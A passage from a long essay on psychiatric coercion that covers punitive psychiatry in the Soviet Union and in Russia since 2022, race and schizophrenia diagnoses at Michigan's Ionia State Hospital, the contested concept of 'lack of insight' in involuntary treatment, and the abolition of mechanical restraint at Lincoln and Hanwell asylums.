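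Western psychiatrists responded slowly. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out copies of forensic reports on well-known dissidents, but the World Psychiatric Association took no position at its congress that year. In 1973 thirteen Western psychiatrists attended a meeting at the Serbsky Institute, where they looked at six case records and took part in examining one dissident. They reached no firm conclusion, but Soviet propagandists announced that they had confirmed the diagnoses. In 1977 the association adopted an ethical code, the Declaration of Hawaii, and passed a resolution condemning the Soviet abuse. The Soviet psychiatric society left the association in early 1983, as the issue increasingly dominated the association's affairs, and returned conditionally in 1989. Van Voren believes that loss of face helped end the abuse. The Soviet Union was also liberalising by 1989,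 so it is hard to say how much the pressure achieved by itself.

### Compulsory treatment in Russia since 2022

The practice almost stopped when the Soviet Union broke up, but began to return in the following decades. Van Voren told Reuters in 2025 that he had recorded an average of about five political cases a year in Russia between 2015 and 2021, and about 23 a year since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

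For its 2026 report *You're Not Getting Out of Here*, the human rights project APUS spent two years interviewing prisoners on psychiatric wards, their lawyers, psychiatrists and former prison staff. Two of its writers, using pseudonyms, said in Meduza's *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* that the Soviet system had not come back. Their interviewees said doctors worked from defendants' existing medical histories and did not invent illnesses. The state also needs psychiatry less, since it can silence critics with prison terms and fines. But state investigators often start the process and tell the hospital how they want the person held. If a prisoner appeals against a finding of insanity, the appeal may be treated as further evidence of insanity. Families who ask for a second opinion face the same problem, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increasingly Uses Forced Psychiatric Treatment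 to Silence Political Dissent*.

Olga Kuzmina, an environmental activist, tied herself to a tree in a Moscow park to protest against a building project. She refused to speak to the hospital doctors who assessed her. After a few days, they diagnosed schizotypal personality disorder, and her records mention a "tendency towards litigiousness and remonstration". The court ordered treatment, citing in its ruling her "open challenge to public order" (The Moscow Times, 2023). The Russian psychiatrist Vladimir Mendelevich told Safonova that this diagnosis is the modern equivalent of sluggish schizophrenia. APUS takes the view that the old invented diagnoses are gone, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. Schizotypal disorder is a recognised diagnosis in other countries too, but the doctors had little evidence for diagnosing it in Kuzmina.

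Compulsory treatment has no fixed term. A medical board reviews each patient every six months, and lawyers told Safonova that patients must admit to being ill and "reflect critically" on what they did. One lawyer, Roman Kachanov, said doctors ask patients about the war and tell those who oppose it that they have not recovered. One answer does count as recovery, so this is not quite a self-confirming reading. But that answer is a political opinion, which a patient can give without any change in health.

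Russian psychiatrists do not always go along with this. Kutovoy, a lawyer or activist, told Index on Censorship that in many cases they had refused to hospitalise dissidents, including a man police had detained for wearing an "I'm against Putin" T-shirt. In Krasnoyarsk, an outpatient psychiatrist wrote that the activist Olga Suvorova was fixated on helping other people, but the hospital that then held her for three weeks found no disorder. Doctors have recommended a less restrictive hospital for Alexander Gabyshev, a shaman who set out on foot to drive Vladimir Putin from the Kremlin, but the courts have repeatedly refused. Some of the people in treatment are ill. The psychologist and activist Lyubov Vinogradova rejects the idea that doctors commit completely healthy people, though she thinks they lean towards finding insanity in unclear cases.

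The same state can also make the opposite mistake and treat a symptom as manipulation. Political Prisoners Memorial's *Political Repression and Political Prisoners in Russia in 2025* (2026) describes Dmitry Rupenko, who attempted suicide at least four times while awaiting trial for treason. Doctors ordered his transfer to a psychiatric hospital each time, but the prison never sent him. Its staff called the attempts "manipulations".

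Published counts of political patients look inconsistent at first:

| Number | What it counts | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 86 | Cases in court records since February 2022 | August 2024 | Safonova |
| At least 84 | Political defendants sent for treatment since 2022, counted by the legal aid group OVD-Info | 2026 | Meduza |
| 49 | People in treatment, counted by Memorial | October 2024 | The Moscow Times |
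| 48 | People in treatment, counted by Memorial | February 2025 | Reuters |
| 57 | People in treatment, counted by Memorial | June 2026 | UNITED24 Media |
| 63 | People in treatment, counted by OVD-Info | June 2026 | UNITED24 Media |

The two highest numbers count everyone sent since 2022, and the others count people in treatment on a given date. CNE.news' *Russia uses punitive psychiatry just as in the Soviet time* gives a United Nations rapporteur's figure of 51 documented cases in September 2025, which is close to Memorial's. The 84 is later than the 86 but smaller, so the two cannot come from the same list. Court records and a rights group's judgement about which cases are political will not match exactly. If OVD-Info's two figures use the same definition, most of the people sent since 2022 are still in treatment.

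Either way, this is a small part of the repression. Political Prisoners Memorial knows of about 6,700 people whom the authorities began prosecuting for political reasons from 2022 to 2025. The 84 are a little over 1% of them. Safonova reports much higher shares, one in 24 based on court records and one in ten based on a historian's estimate. The gap may be partly because Memorial's total includes Ukrainian prisoners of war, people in occupied territory and people whose cases have not reached a verdict.

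The rise in political prosecutions probably explains only part of the rise in compulsory treatment, though one APUS author suspects it explains all of it. New prosecutions rose by about 18% between 2022 and 2023, while according to the Russian outlet Agentstvo, treatment orders in 2023 were five times their 2021–2022 average. But orders lag behind charges, and the numbers are small. They may soon be harder to check, because Russia put OVD-Info on its list of "extremists" on 4 June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Russia*, 2026).

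### Ionia State Hospital

The main source for the Michigan case is the psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl's *The Protest Psychosis*. Metzl and an assistant catalogued the charts of nearly 600 randomly selected patients who had entered the Ionia State Hospital for the Criminally Insane between the late 1920s and the early 1970s. He also interviewed surviving staff but found no surviving patients. He quotes the charts word for word, but to protect privacy he changed names and merged details from different people into single cases, so readers cannot check any one history.

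Up to the 1950s, the schizophrenic patients in these charts were often lower-middle-class men and women who had fallen on hard times. Most of the women were white. One woman, whom Metzl calls Alice Wilson, came to Ionia in the 1940s after causing a disturbance in a general store. The charts from the 1960s and 1970s describe working-class men from Detroit, with convictions ranging from homicide to destroying property during civil unrest. Eight in ten of these men's charts had the word "negro" on the first page. Paranoid schizophrenia was by far the most common diagnosis, and one ward note reads "Paranoid against his doctors and the police."

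Metzl found a similar shift outside the hospital. According to Carl Bell's 2011 review of *The Protest Psychosis*, Metzl examined 300 research articles from 1950 to 1980 and found that leading journals in the 1960s and 1970s used language of hostility and aggression more for black patients. In a 1968 article, the psychiatrists Bromberg and Simon coined the term "protest psychosis" and linked the Black Power movement to delusions and violence in black men.

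The official description of schizophrenia changed in the same year. The first American diagnostic manual, DSM-I (1952), had called the illness a "schizophrenic reaction", as if the patient were responding to something. DSM-II (1968) dropped the word "reaction" and described the paranoid patient as frequently hostile and aggressive. DSM-I had already mentioned hostility and aggression under the paranoid type, though Metzl's book treats the change as important. A 1974 advertisement for the antipsychotic Haldol in a psychiatric journal showed an angry black man with a clenched fist in a city street and recommended the drug for "assaultive and belligerent" patients. The manufacturer evidently expected psychiatrists to recognise the picture, but the advertisement does not show how doctors at Ionia had made their diagnoses, many of them years earlier.

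The obvious rival explanation is that the hospital emptied. In the 1960s and 1970s, American states discharged most of their psychiatric patients, and Michigan reclassified many of the criminally insane as insane so that they could be released. Suppose a hospital has 80 white patients and 20 black patients, and it discharges 75 of the white patients because they seem harmless. Black patients then make up 80% of those who remain, even though no doctor has diagnosed anybody differently.

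Metzl considered this explanation and rejected it as a full account, because many of the men arrived after the hospital had begun to close. His objection rules out the simplest version, in which the men were left behind as others were discharged. But Ionia could still take people whom the prisons found too violent or whom officials judged dangerous to the community. If more and more of the men in Detroit's courts and prisons were black, this rule alone would have changed who was admitted. Judgements of dangerousness may also have depended on race. The change in the hospital's overall population cannot separate these explanations. A better test would compare black and white men with similar offences and symptoms, before and after the 1960s.

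Some of the diagnoses were right. In some charts, families reported that the patient had been hearing voices for a long time. Other men developed symptoms only in prison. One man's notes mention nine months in solitary confinement and then describe him as combative and apparently delusional. Metzl does not think that misdiagnosis, racist doctors or the men's own symptoms fully explain what happened. He argues that the meaning of schizophrenia had gradually shifted, in journals and newspapers as well as on the wards, until an angry black man from Detroit looked like a typical case. If so, a doctor at Ionia could have followed the textbooks conscientiously and still diagnosed dissent as schizophrenia.

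The clearest sign of trouble at Ionia is how long it kept some patients, whether or not their diagnoses were right. Some charts contain yearly letters from patients asking to leave, as many as thirty in a stack. A few patients wrote that they thought they were cured, which a doctor might reasonably doubt, but others wrote that the hospital had no right to keep them after their sentences ended, which anyone could have checked against the court's order and the law. Staff gave answers such as "Perhaps next year", and each stack ended with a death certificate. Koryagin's Soviet patients seem to have been held for about as long as the maximum sentence for their supposed crimes, while Ionia held many men well beyond the sentences they had actually received.

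## "Lack of insight" on today's psychiatric wards

Some of the men at Ionia did have schizophrenia, and people with schizophrenia often do not believe they are ill. Psychiatrists call this a lack of insight. It can make refusal very hard to interpret. A patient who is certain the police have put a transmitter in his head sees no reason to take a drug for it, but a patient who knows she is ill may refuse the same drug because of its side effects. A busy doctor can describe both as lacking insight.

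Ireland's Mental Health Act 2001 does not mention insight, but doctors there regularly cite a lack of it in admission forms and tribunal reports, according to McDonald (2025) in *Insight and involuntary care*. McDonald, an Irish psychiatrist, thinks the concept is worth keeping if doctors use it more narrowly. About 2,500 people a year undergo involuntary care in Ireland, and over 80% of them have a psychotic illness.

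### What insight means and how psychiatrists score it

*Insight and use of community treatment orders* (Dawson and Mullen, 2008) gives a common definition of insight, which has three parts: recognising that one has a mental illness, recognising unusual experiences such as hallucinations as part of it, and complying with treatment. Patients can have one without the others. McEvoy and colleagues found in 1989 that many hospital patients with schizophrenia denied being ill or needing treatment, yet were clearly willing to take medication.

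The best-known figure on lack of insight comes from the World Health Organization's International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, published in 1973. The study rated insight as present if a patient showed some awareness of an emotional illness, and as absent if the patient vigorously denied being disturbed. By this standard, 97% of the patients lacked insight, and lack of insight was the most common feature of schizophrenia in the study.

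Later figures are lower. *Insight in Severe Mental Illness* (Husted, 1999) cites two large multinational studies that found a lack of insight in 89% and 81% of patients. Husted, a clinical psychologist, argues that the law makes involuntary treatment too difficult, but concedes that these studies counted disagreement with the clinician's diagnosis as lack of insight. Using a more detailed scale, Amador and colleagues found that 57% of 412 inpatients with schizophrenia were moderately or severely unaware of having a mental disorder. The studies covered different patients, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the highest ones are probably due partly to a crude definition.

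Some scales also score whether a patient accepts treatment. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard measure of schizophrenia symptoms, rates lack of insight on seven levels. A patient who denies any illness or need for treatment but takes the medicine is at level 6, "severe". Refusing the medicine moves the same patient to level 7, "extreme". Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen (2020), in *Removing Compliance*, find it strange that someone who sees no need for a drug should show more insight by taking it. Another scale, the Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, gives up to 14 points, four of them for accepting treatment and asking for it, so a patient who recognised every symptom but refused all treatment could score no more than 10.

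When researchers use a scale like this to show that poor insight leads to refusal, they are partly measuring refusal twice. Dawson and Mullen warn about the same circularity in decisions about individual patients.

### Evidence that the impairment is real

Studies that measure insight without asking about treatment avoid this problem. In 1976 Van Putten and colleagues used the WHO definition to compare 29 people with schizophrenia who habitually refused their drugs with 30 who took them. Seven of the refusers had insight, meaning they recognised that they were ill, compared with 18 of the others. Refusal was evidence of impaired insight in this group, but a doctor who inferred it whenever a patient refused would have been wrong about one refuser in four. The link may be weaker in other groups, since Dawson and Mullen cite a 2000 study that found no reliable association between compliance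 and awareness of illness.

Unawareness can have a physical cause. People with anosognosia have been disabled by a stroke or other brain injury but do not know it, and may insist that they can walk normally when one side of the body is paralysed. In 1988 Bisiach described an examiner who placed a patient's paralysed hand between his own two hands and asked whose hands they were. The patient replied blandly that all three must be the examiner's. This is not stubbornness, and McDonald thinks that unawareness in schizophrenia often isn't either. Some researchers, including Amador, want doctors to use the word anosognosia for unawareness in schizophrenia too. In support, Husted cites studies in which patients with less awareness did worse on tests of the frontal and parietal lobes of the brain.

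However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. Doctors can demonstrate that an arm is paralysed, but they have no objective test for schizophrenia, so a patient who is said to be unaware of the illness may be disagreeing with the doctor about whether it is there. The research on brain function is also mixed. Some studies found no link between insight and performance on tests of brain function, and Husted reports one explanation, that schizophrenia could produce lack of insight directly, as a primary symptom. If the disease can be said to cause the unawareness whether or not there is a link, these tests cannot settle the question. McDonald also cites a meta-analysis showing that insight can improve with metacognitive training, a group therapy that works on errors of reasoning, so at least some of the impairment is less fixed than the word anosognosia suggests.

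The choice of term also has legal consequences. American psychiatrists used to speak of "denial of illness", an idea from psychoanalysis. Gong (2017) argues that "impaired insight" fitted better into laws about who is able to choose, because "denial" sounded too much like something a patient does.

Patients with poorer insight also tend to have more severe psychotic symptoms, function less well socially and experience more coercion. Husted reports a relapse rate 3.7 times higher among people with schizophrenia who do not take their medication, but acknowledges that a more severe illness might cause both the poor insight and the relapses. However, *Mapping Insight Dimensions and Symptom Dynamics in Schizophrenia* notes that researchers have linked good insight to depressive symptoms, and that becoming aware of the illness can distress patients who expect others to look down on them. Someone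 may therefore resist a diagnosis partly because they understand what it will mean for them.

Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from patients who change their minds. Husted describes a study in which Schwartz and colleagues assessed 24 patients whom staff had medicated against their will. At discharge, 17 agreed that staff had been right to override their refusal. Patients who are about to leave a hospital have reasons to be agreeable, but some say much the same after a long time at home. Dawson and Mullen interviewed 42 New Zealanders with experience of community treatment orders, which oblige people to accept treatment while living outside hospital. One of them, James, used to think his order was a waste of time but now thought it had been quite good. Some patients with good insight valued the order as an "insurance policy" that would get them into hospital early in a relapse.

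The responses of the seven patients in the Schwartz study who still disagreed are harder to interpret. The researchers described most of them as extremely grandiose and in psychotic denial. They may well have been right, since these patients had improved little and still had symptoms such as disorganised thinking. But if agreement is taken to show that the treatment was right and disagreement that the patient is still ill, no survey result can show that forced treatment was a mistake. The patients who disagreed had also been in hospital almost four times as often as the others, which could mean that they were more seriously ill or that they knew more about what they were refusing.

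Surveys of former patients also tend to miss the people most opposed to treatment. Dawson and Mullen identified 103 eligible patients and excluded 19 who seemed unable to take part. Another 34 declined and eight dropped out. Dawson and Mullen acknowledge that the remaining 42 may have been unusually content with their orders.

### On a Canadian ward

For *When Lay Knowledge is a Symptom* (2022), Rivest spent four months shadowing social workers in the acute mental health unit of a Canadian general hospital to see how staff use the concept from day to day. She followed them on morning rounds and sat in on intake interviews, case conferences and family meetings. She also interviewed three social workers, two managers and ten patients. The unit had a locked wing for patients whom staff considered a risk to themselves or others, and a central ward with more freedom, more visitors and activities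 such as yoga. Patients had to take part in the activities and take their medication as prescribed before they could go home.

A social worker whom Rivest calls Natalie said that patients with good insight "will say yes to everything because they realize they need help". She admitted this was a utopian ideal. When insight was missing, she said, staff worked "against the grain" and had to distance themselves. Rivest found that patients with poor insight had shorter conversations with staff, which would have given them less chance to explain a refusal.

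One of the patients, Stephanie, had received nearly ten forced injections during an earlier stay because she would not accept being in hospital. During her most recent stay she understood why she needed to be there, but she refused treatment and went on what she called an "everything strike". She stopped eating, washing, speaking and getting out of bed. She told Rivest that she had been uncomfortable with what had happened to her and had not wanted to be there. Staff persuaded her to do one thing one day and another the next, and eventually she began drinking water and a nutritional supplement again.

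Rivest classes Stephanie as an "intractable" patient. Such patients understand why they are in hospital but do not accept the reason, so staff credit them with less insight. Stephanie's own account makes the strike sound like a protest. If what had happened to her included the injections, the strike may also have been a case of looping, like those Goffman described at St Elizabeths. But people also stop eating and speaking because they are severely depressed or psychotic, and Stephanie was not telling anyone why she had stopped. Staff could not wait to find out, because a person who does not drink is soon in danger. Asking her for one small thing a day was a good response either way, because it got her drinking again without first requiring her to agree that she was ill.

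Staff also told Rivest that when patients kept refusing treatment, some psychiatrists lowered the dose of certain medicines so that the patients could not argue their case effectively at a hearing. Rivest recorded this in her notes as something staff had reported, which does not establish whether or how often it happened. A psychiatrist who did this would be manufacturing the evidence of incapacity that the hearing was meant to examine.

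Rivest's sample probably leans towards patients who got on well with the unit, because she recruited them through a weekly recreational group and staff decided who could attend. Most of the ten viewed their stay positively overall, although some criticised the coercion. All of them were white. Her criticism of staff also seems too broad in one place. A patient she calls Mrs Latour introduced herself as a medical professional and an attorney. Staff decided that she had no insight and waited until she could hold a conversation before discussing treatment. Rivest adds that in such situations psychiatrists can grant or withdraw privileges, apply to prolong an involuntary stay or declare a patient incapable of consenting, and she regards these measures as treating patients like children. That criticism is reasonable when privileges are withdrawn to encourage good behaviour, but a finding of incapacity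 may be correct for someone who cannot yet hold a conversation.

### In charts and tribunals

Pilling, Daley, Gibson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing ‘Insight’, Determining Agency and Autonomy*, analysed 120 inpatient charts from a large psychiatric institution in Toronto. They argue that psychiatrists used "insight" to discount views that differed from the medical model and to justify compulsory treatment. Psychiatrists were more likely to credit patients with insight if they thought and lived like middle-class, heterosexual white men, and less likely if they explained their distress in spiritual terms or as the result of trauma such as sexual violence. In one chart, psychiatrists respected a man's ambivalence about electroconvulsive therapy and encouraged him to make the decision himself, which Pilling and colleagues found remarkable.

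A chart records the psychiatrist's version of a conversation, so it cannot show how ill the patient was. Some of the differences may reflect illness as well as prejudice. A woman may have survived an assault and also be psychotic, and a chart that describes her account of the assault as poor insight may be wrong about the assault even if it is right that she is psychotic.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for the wrong done to speakers who are believed too little because of prejudice or the way an institution works. A psychiatric patient suffers it when, for example, a doctor dismisses their report of side effects because of their diagnosis, without checking whether the drug might have caused them.

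Kate Diesfeld's research suggests that mental health tribunals, which ought to be able to catch such mistakes, often take the clinician's word. According to Curk and colleagues' summary of her work, decisions about a person's liberty often depended on clinicians' perceptions of insight, and tribunals rarely received evidence of how the clinicians had assessed it. Diesfeld cites studies in which perceived lack of insight was sometimes the only symptom that decided the case, and in which non-compliance was the most common reason for refusing discharge. Psychiatrists in a separate interview study treated compliance as the proof of insight. Where tribunals defer to clinicians who reason this way, a patient's refusal of medication counts as evidence of a lack of insight, which then becomes the reason to keep treating the patient by force.

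Diesfeld and a colleague also examined 25 tribunal decisions from Victoria, Australia. The decisions rarely explained what insight meant, though they often implied that patients had more or less of it on an undefined scale. Diesfeld points out that an advocate can hardly dispute a patient's lack of insight if the term is undefined. For instance, if a woman agrees that she is mentally ill and needs treatment but rejects the particular diagnosis, her lawyer cannot tell whether she has insight.

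The problem also appears in Sweden, where professionals who take part in mental health court proceedings have used lack of insight to argue for all three legal criteria for involuntary care, according to *Absence of insight as a catch-all extra-legislative factor* (2020). In *Institutionalized ignorance in court*, Eriksson (2026) argues that such courts offer reassurance about procedure more than sustained scrutiny of the treatment.

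Dawson and Mullen think that some of these objections go too far. Courts often hear about a patient's previous stays in hospital, although the law may not mention them, because they help show whether a legal test is met. Evidence about insight can be relevant in the same way, for instance to whether someone would take medication voluntarily. This is a fair reason to hear the evidence, but a tribunal that has been told only that insight is "poor" cannot judge whether it is relevant, because that depends on what the patient is unaware of and how anybody knows.

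### Psychiatrists who want a narrower concept

Some psychiatrists accept much of this criticism but still want to keep the concept. In *Insight into “Insight”*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab argues that a person with insight into psychosis knows that something extraordinary has happened to them, that it has affected their life, and that their experience no longer matches the world other people share. They do not have to agree with a doctor, a diagnostic label or a theory about chemical imbalances. Psychiatrists themselves disagree about labels and do not know what causes mental illness. A patient who calls their experience a spiritual crisis may have as much insight as one who calls it a brain disorder.

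Aftab's definition would change how we interpret some of the statistics. Husted cites a survey of people attending rehabilitation centres in which only 8% believed that they had a brain disorder, and treats the low figure as a sign of impaired insight. But 60% of the same people thought that a combination of medication and talking therapy was helpful. Under Aftab's definition, we can't infer much about their insight from their views about the brain.

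Aftab also rejects the idea that lack of insight is only a disagreement with one doctor. He recalls a court hearing about forced medication where a patient disputed the physician's testimony. The judge asked the patient about his involvement with the CIA, and his answer made his delusion obvious to everyone present. Families often notice too. Gigante and Castel (2004), in *Insight into schizophrenia*, interviewed 40 outpatients in São Paulo and their relatives, using two versions of the same insight scale. The relatives averaged 13.0 and the patients 8.75, and the gap was much wider for recognising the illness than for accepting treatment. Cultural differences between doctor and patient cannot easily explain this gap, though people probably find it easier to accept a frightening diagnosis for a relative than for themselves.

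Aftab's appeal to the wider community works well for judging whether the CIA is following someone. It would have worked less well in the Soviet Union, where many psychiatrists sincerely agreed that dissidents were ill. Agreement among observers is better evidence when they could have found out if the patient were right.

McDonald would often replace "lack of insight" with "unaware of illness", and gives the example of John, a young man with bipolar disorder. John recovers from a manic episode at 19 and takes lithium, though he says it dulls his emotions. He does well at medical school. At 23 he stops the lithium, and three months later he is sleeping badly, overspending and planning to give up medicine to become a famous musician. He objects loudly to being in hospital. After four weeks of treatment he has recovered, and he willingly keeps taking lithium and passes his exams.

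John refuses treatment twice, and the two decisions need different explanations. When he stopped lithium he was well and had a reason, even if stopping was unwise. In hospital he was manic and could not weigh what the doctors told him. McDonald says that if a fully recovered patient still refuses preventive medication, doctors should generally treat this as a capable decision, and should not use involuntary care to prevent a relapse. McDonald also admits that assessing insight is "inherently value laden and lacks objectivity", which is a good reason to ask for more than the assessor's conclusion.

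### Telling impairment from disagreement

Doctors can learn more about a refusal by asking whether the patient can describe the view they reject. Most of the people Dawson and Mullen interviewed clearly understood that others thought they needed treatment, and knew what might happen if they stopped it. The Schedule for the Assessment of Insight has a supplementary question about how patients feel when people do not believe them. The answers range from "they're lying" through "I wonder whether something's wrong with me" to "that's when I know I'm sick". In a pilot study of 18 patients, the answers matched psychiatrists' ratings of insight fairly well. But patients who can describe the other view may not be able to weigh it. Aftab has met patients who knew that a belief sounded delusional and were still sure it was true. Husted warns that very psychotic people can briefly repeat phrases they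 think the interviewer wants to hear, such as "I'll take my medicine".

Patients' reasons are often more informative. Someone who refuses a drug because it made them feel dulled last time is reporting an experience that a doctor can ask about and perhaps check in the notes. Someone who says the drug is poison may have a delusion, or may be putting the same complaint more strongly, so the doctor needs to ask what they mean. Curk and colleagues object that the clinician still decides which reasons count. They also note that people may keep smoking without giving any reason. Silence or a bad reason is therefore weak evidence of impairment, but a reason that depends on a delusion is much stronger evidence.

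Asking whether patients judge other people by the same standard also helps to distinguish a blind spot about their own illness from an unusual opinion, such as that hearing voices is never a sign of illness. Husted describes a study by Startup in which patients with schizophrenia and poor insight recognised psychotic symptoms as mental illness in others but not in themselves. John Wing and colleagues had found something similar in 1964, when they questioned 113 men with schizophrenia who were about to leave hospital. Only 20% said that they had been mentally ill, but 46% would regard a person who reported hearing voices as mentally ill. Another 52% preferred words such as "nerves" or "strain" for their own trouble, so some of the gap was about vocabulary.

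*Use of psychopathology vignettes by patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder* (1993) separated whether patients notice a symptom from whether they consider it a sign of mental illness, two questions that the term "lack of insight" combines. The researchers described typical features of schizophrenia in everyday language. Twenty-six patients rated how far they showed each feature and how far it was a sign of mental illness, and one physician answered the same questions about each patient. The patients often did not see in themselves the disorganised thinking, apathy and blunted emotion that the physician saw. With hallucinations and suspiciousness, they disagreed with the physician about whether these were signs of illness. Not noticing apathy resembles anosognosia more closely than the dispute about hallucinations does, because a patient who reports hearing voices knows they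 are there. However, the only standard of comparison was one physician's judgement, so some of the patients may have been right.

Finally, it matters whether a patient refuses everything or only some things. Patients in the interview study *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* tended to regard depression, anxiety and lack of energy as illness, but took their psychotic experiences as evidence of access to another level of reality. Such a patient might accept help with anxiety and refuse an antipsychotic. Accepting some help shows that the patient is not rejecting all care, though a delusion could still be the reason for refusing the drug. A lack of insight into one illness may also have little bearing on decisions about another. *Dangerous Liaisons?* recounts an English case in which a judge found a woman capable of deciding whether to have an amputation, although she did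 not believe that she had schizophrenia.

The same questions apply to patients who agree. Jeff, one of the New Zealand patients, had a long history of schizophrenia and compulsory admissions. After several years on a community treatment order, he was still sceptical about the diagnosis and the value of medication, but he agreed that he had been "over the edge" and that medication "kept it at bay". He said he would now seek treatment on his own. He said of the order itself, "I just accepted it and kept the peace." His notes listed improved insight and compliance as reasons for ending it. His sister thought his insight might not be the same as the psychiatrists', "but it works for him".

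## The abolition of restraint in English asylums

In the 1830s a few English asylum doctors asked whether patients' violence came from their illness, much as tribunals today ask whether a patient's refusal does. Most of their colleagues took blows and torn clothes as signs of mania and responded with mechanical restraint (devices that confine the limbs, such as strait-waistcoats, leather muffs and chairs with straps). The reformers came to think that these devices caused much of the violence.

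An unsigned review of January 1840, *Of Establishments for the Insane in France*, describes how staff met a fit of violence with violent restraint, which made the patient more violent. A patient in close restraint could not keep clean, and staff then restrained him more closely for being dirty. This is very like the looping that Goffman described at St Elizabeths more than a century later. The review's most extreme example is a naval officer at Bethlem, the old London asylum, who had reportedly threatened a physician. He kept slipping out of the ordinary restraints, so the asylum sent to Newgate prison for a 23-pound iron apparatus, which chained him by the neck to a pillar for nine years.

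### The York Retreat

The reformers had a model, the Retreat, a small asylum that Quakers had opened near York in 1796. Samuel Tuke's *Description of the Retreat* (1813) set out its methods, which became known as moral treatment because they worked on patients' feelings and habits. The Retreat allowed no chains or beatings. Its staff assumed that most patients could respond to reasons and wanted other people's good opinion. Staff still used fear, especially with new arrivals, but Tuke thought the desire for esteem was generally stronger. Patients who behaved well got more comfortable rooms.

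Tuke also thought asylums paid too much attention to safety, and that attendants used safety as an excuse for neglect. The 1840 review repeats his story of visiting an asylum built for security, where he found three keepers playing cards in the middle of the day.

The Retreat kept some use of mechanical restraint, and its superintendent still defended limited use of it in the 1850s. The asylum at Lincoln went further towards abolishing it.

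### Counting restraint at Lincoln

Around 1829, a patient at Lincoln's small charitable asylum, where Edward Parker Charlesworth was physician, died after a night strapped to a bed in a strait-waistcoat. The asylum then made a rule that an attendant had to stay in the room whenever staff used restraints at night. Strapping a patient down no longer saved anyone from sitting up all night, and staff soon used restraints much less.

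Staff also had to record every use of restraint and how long it lasted, and only a medical officer could order it. The asylum kept its instruments of restraint in a single room, where anyone could see how many were in use. Topp (2018), in *Single Rooms, Seclusion and the Non-Restraint Movement in British Asylums, 1838–1844*, describes a book in the entrance hall where visitors could report abuses, and a plan of the building, also in the hall, that let them check whether staff had kept any part of it from them. These precautions were sensible after the scandal at the York Asylum, a separate institution from the Retreat, where officers had concealed deaths and kept false accounts to mislead their own committee. The committee did not know that some of the cells existed.

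Robert Gardiner Hill became Lincoln's house surgeon in 1835. He gave a public lecture there in June 1838 and published it the next year as *Total abolition of personal restraint in the treatment of the insane*, with these yearly totals:

| Year | Patients in the house | Patients restrained | Uses of restraint | Hours under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 (from 16 March) | 72 | 39 | 1,727 | 20,424 |
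| 1830 | 92 | 54 | 2,364 | 27,113 |
| 1831 | 70 | 40 | 1,004 | 10,830 |
| 1832 | 81 | 55 | 1,401 | 15,671 |
| 1833 | 87 | 44 | 1,109 | 12,003 |
| 1834 | 109 | 45 | 647 | 6,597 |
| 1835 | 108 | 28 | 323 | 2,874 |
| 1836 | 115 | 12 | 39 | 334 |

The average time in restraint fell from about 295 hours per patient in 1830 to about three in 1836. Staff used restraint three more times in early 1837, and Hill dated its complete abolition to 22 March.

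Restraint was at its worst in the first full year of the tables, so counting did not reduce it immediately. Between 1830 and 1832 the number of uses fell by 41%, but the share of patients whom staff restrained at some point rose from 59% to 68%. Staff were still restraining most of the same kinds of patients, but less often. The share first fell below half in 1834.

Hill deserves less credit than his lecture suggests, because most of the fall in the use of restraint came before he arrived. His predecessor, Samuel Hadwen, was house surgeon in August 1834, when the asylum reported many successive days without anyone in mechanical restraint. Hadwen later became one of the fiercest critics of total abolition.

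Hill had some evidence that restraint did not fall merely because Lincoln had begun to admit calmer patients. Staff had restrained 169 people between 1829 and 1835, and 43 of them were still in the asylum at the end of that period. Over the next two years, 40 of the 43 spent no time in restraint, and the other three spent only a few hours. Some had probably calmed down with time, as people often do after an acute episode, but staff restrained only 12 people in all of 1836, even though the asylum was also taking in new patients.

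The cause of the change is harder to identify because Lincoln altered so much at once. Asked what replaced coercion, Hill listed "classification—watchfulness—vigilant and unceasing attendance by day and by night", along with kindness, occupation and comfort. Classification meant grouping patients by their condition, so that the agitated did not disturb the rest. The asylum also chose attendants for their good temper and strength, set a night watch and put glass in the doors. Hill thought restraint was never necessary in a suitable building with enough suitable staff. His figures do not show what would happen if an asylum without these things stopped using restraint.

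The 1840 review admired Lincoln but found its patients strangely quiet. They moved about less and talked less to visitors than patients in any other asylum the reviewer knew. Constant watching might have caused this, but the reviewer also suggested that keepers might be frightening patients into submission. Hill's figures could not have settled the question, because they covered only the use of restraint.

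### Conolly at Hanwell

Lincoln's example might have stayed local if John Conolly had not followed it at Hanwell, the Middlesex county asylum west of London, which held about 800 poor patients. Conolly became its superintendent in June 1839. In July as many as 18 patients were in restraint on one day. By the middle of August there were none, and the asylum's daily list, which ran to the end of October, showed no cases after 20 September. Patients sometimes tore bedding, broke windows, hit people or tried to escape, but staff thought this was becoming rarer.

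These details come from the 1840 review, which Conolly may well have written himself, since Topp names him as a reviewer of Hill's lecture. Still, a change in the patients could hardly explain a fall within about ten weeks. Better care might explain some of it. Suzuki (1995), in *The Politics and Ideology of Non-Restraint*, found that the magistrates who ran Hanwell had just raised weekly spending per patient by about 60%. The asylum hired more attendants and began to give patients meat, bread and cheese instead of gruel and broth. Hanwell also had less restraint to abolish, since the 18 people restrained were only about 2% of its patients.

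The magistrates had an interest in the matter too, because they were competing with the central government over who ran the better institutions. One of them, John Adams, sent Conolly to visit the Lincoln asylum and then defended non-restraint in more than twenty pseudonymous articles in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suzuki complains that earlier historians of the movement relied too much on what its pioneers said about themselves.

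Conolly thought that restraint had ruined the attendants' work. He called it "the grand substitute for inspection, superintendence, cleanliness, and every kind attention". Hanwell's doors had inspection plates, covered openings through which staff could look into a room, and he said that attendants used them properly only some time after the restraints had gone. Once attendants could no longer tie up difficult patients, they had to watch them. Conolly also watched the attendants, and wore specially made soft slippers on his night rounds to catch them neglecting their duties.

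Conolly also looked for the causes of violence in the ward itself, and believed that a harsh tone of voice, or even the way someone shut a door, could provoke a patient. Yet he thought long conversations with patients were "generally useless, and now and then mischievous", and he advised staff to keep their remarks short. He could therefore take an outburst as a sign that something was wrong on the ward, but he had largely given up the simplest way to find out what, which was to talk with the patient.

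### Foucault's criticism

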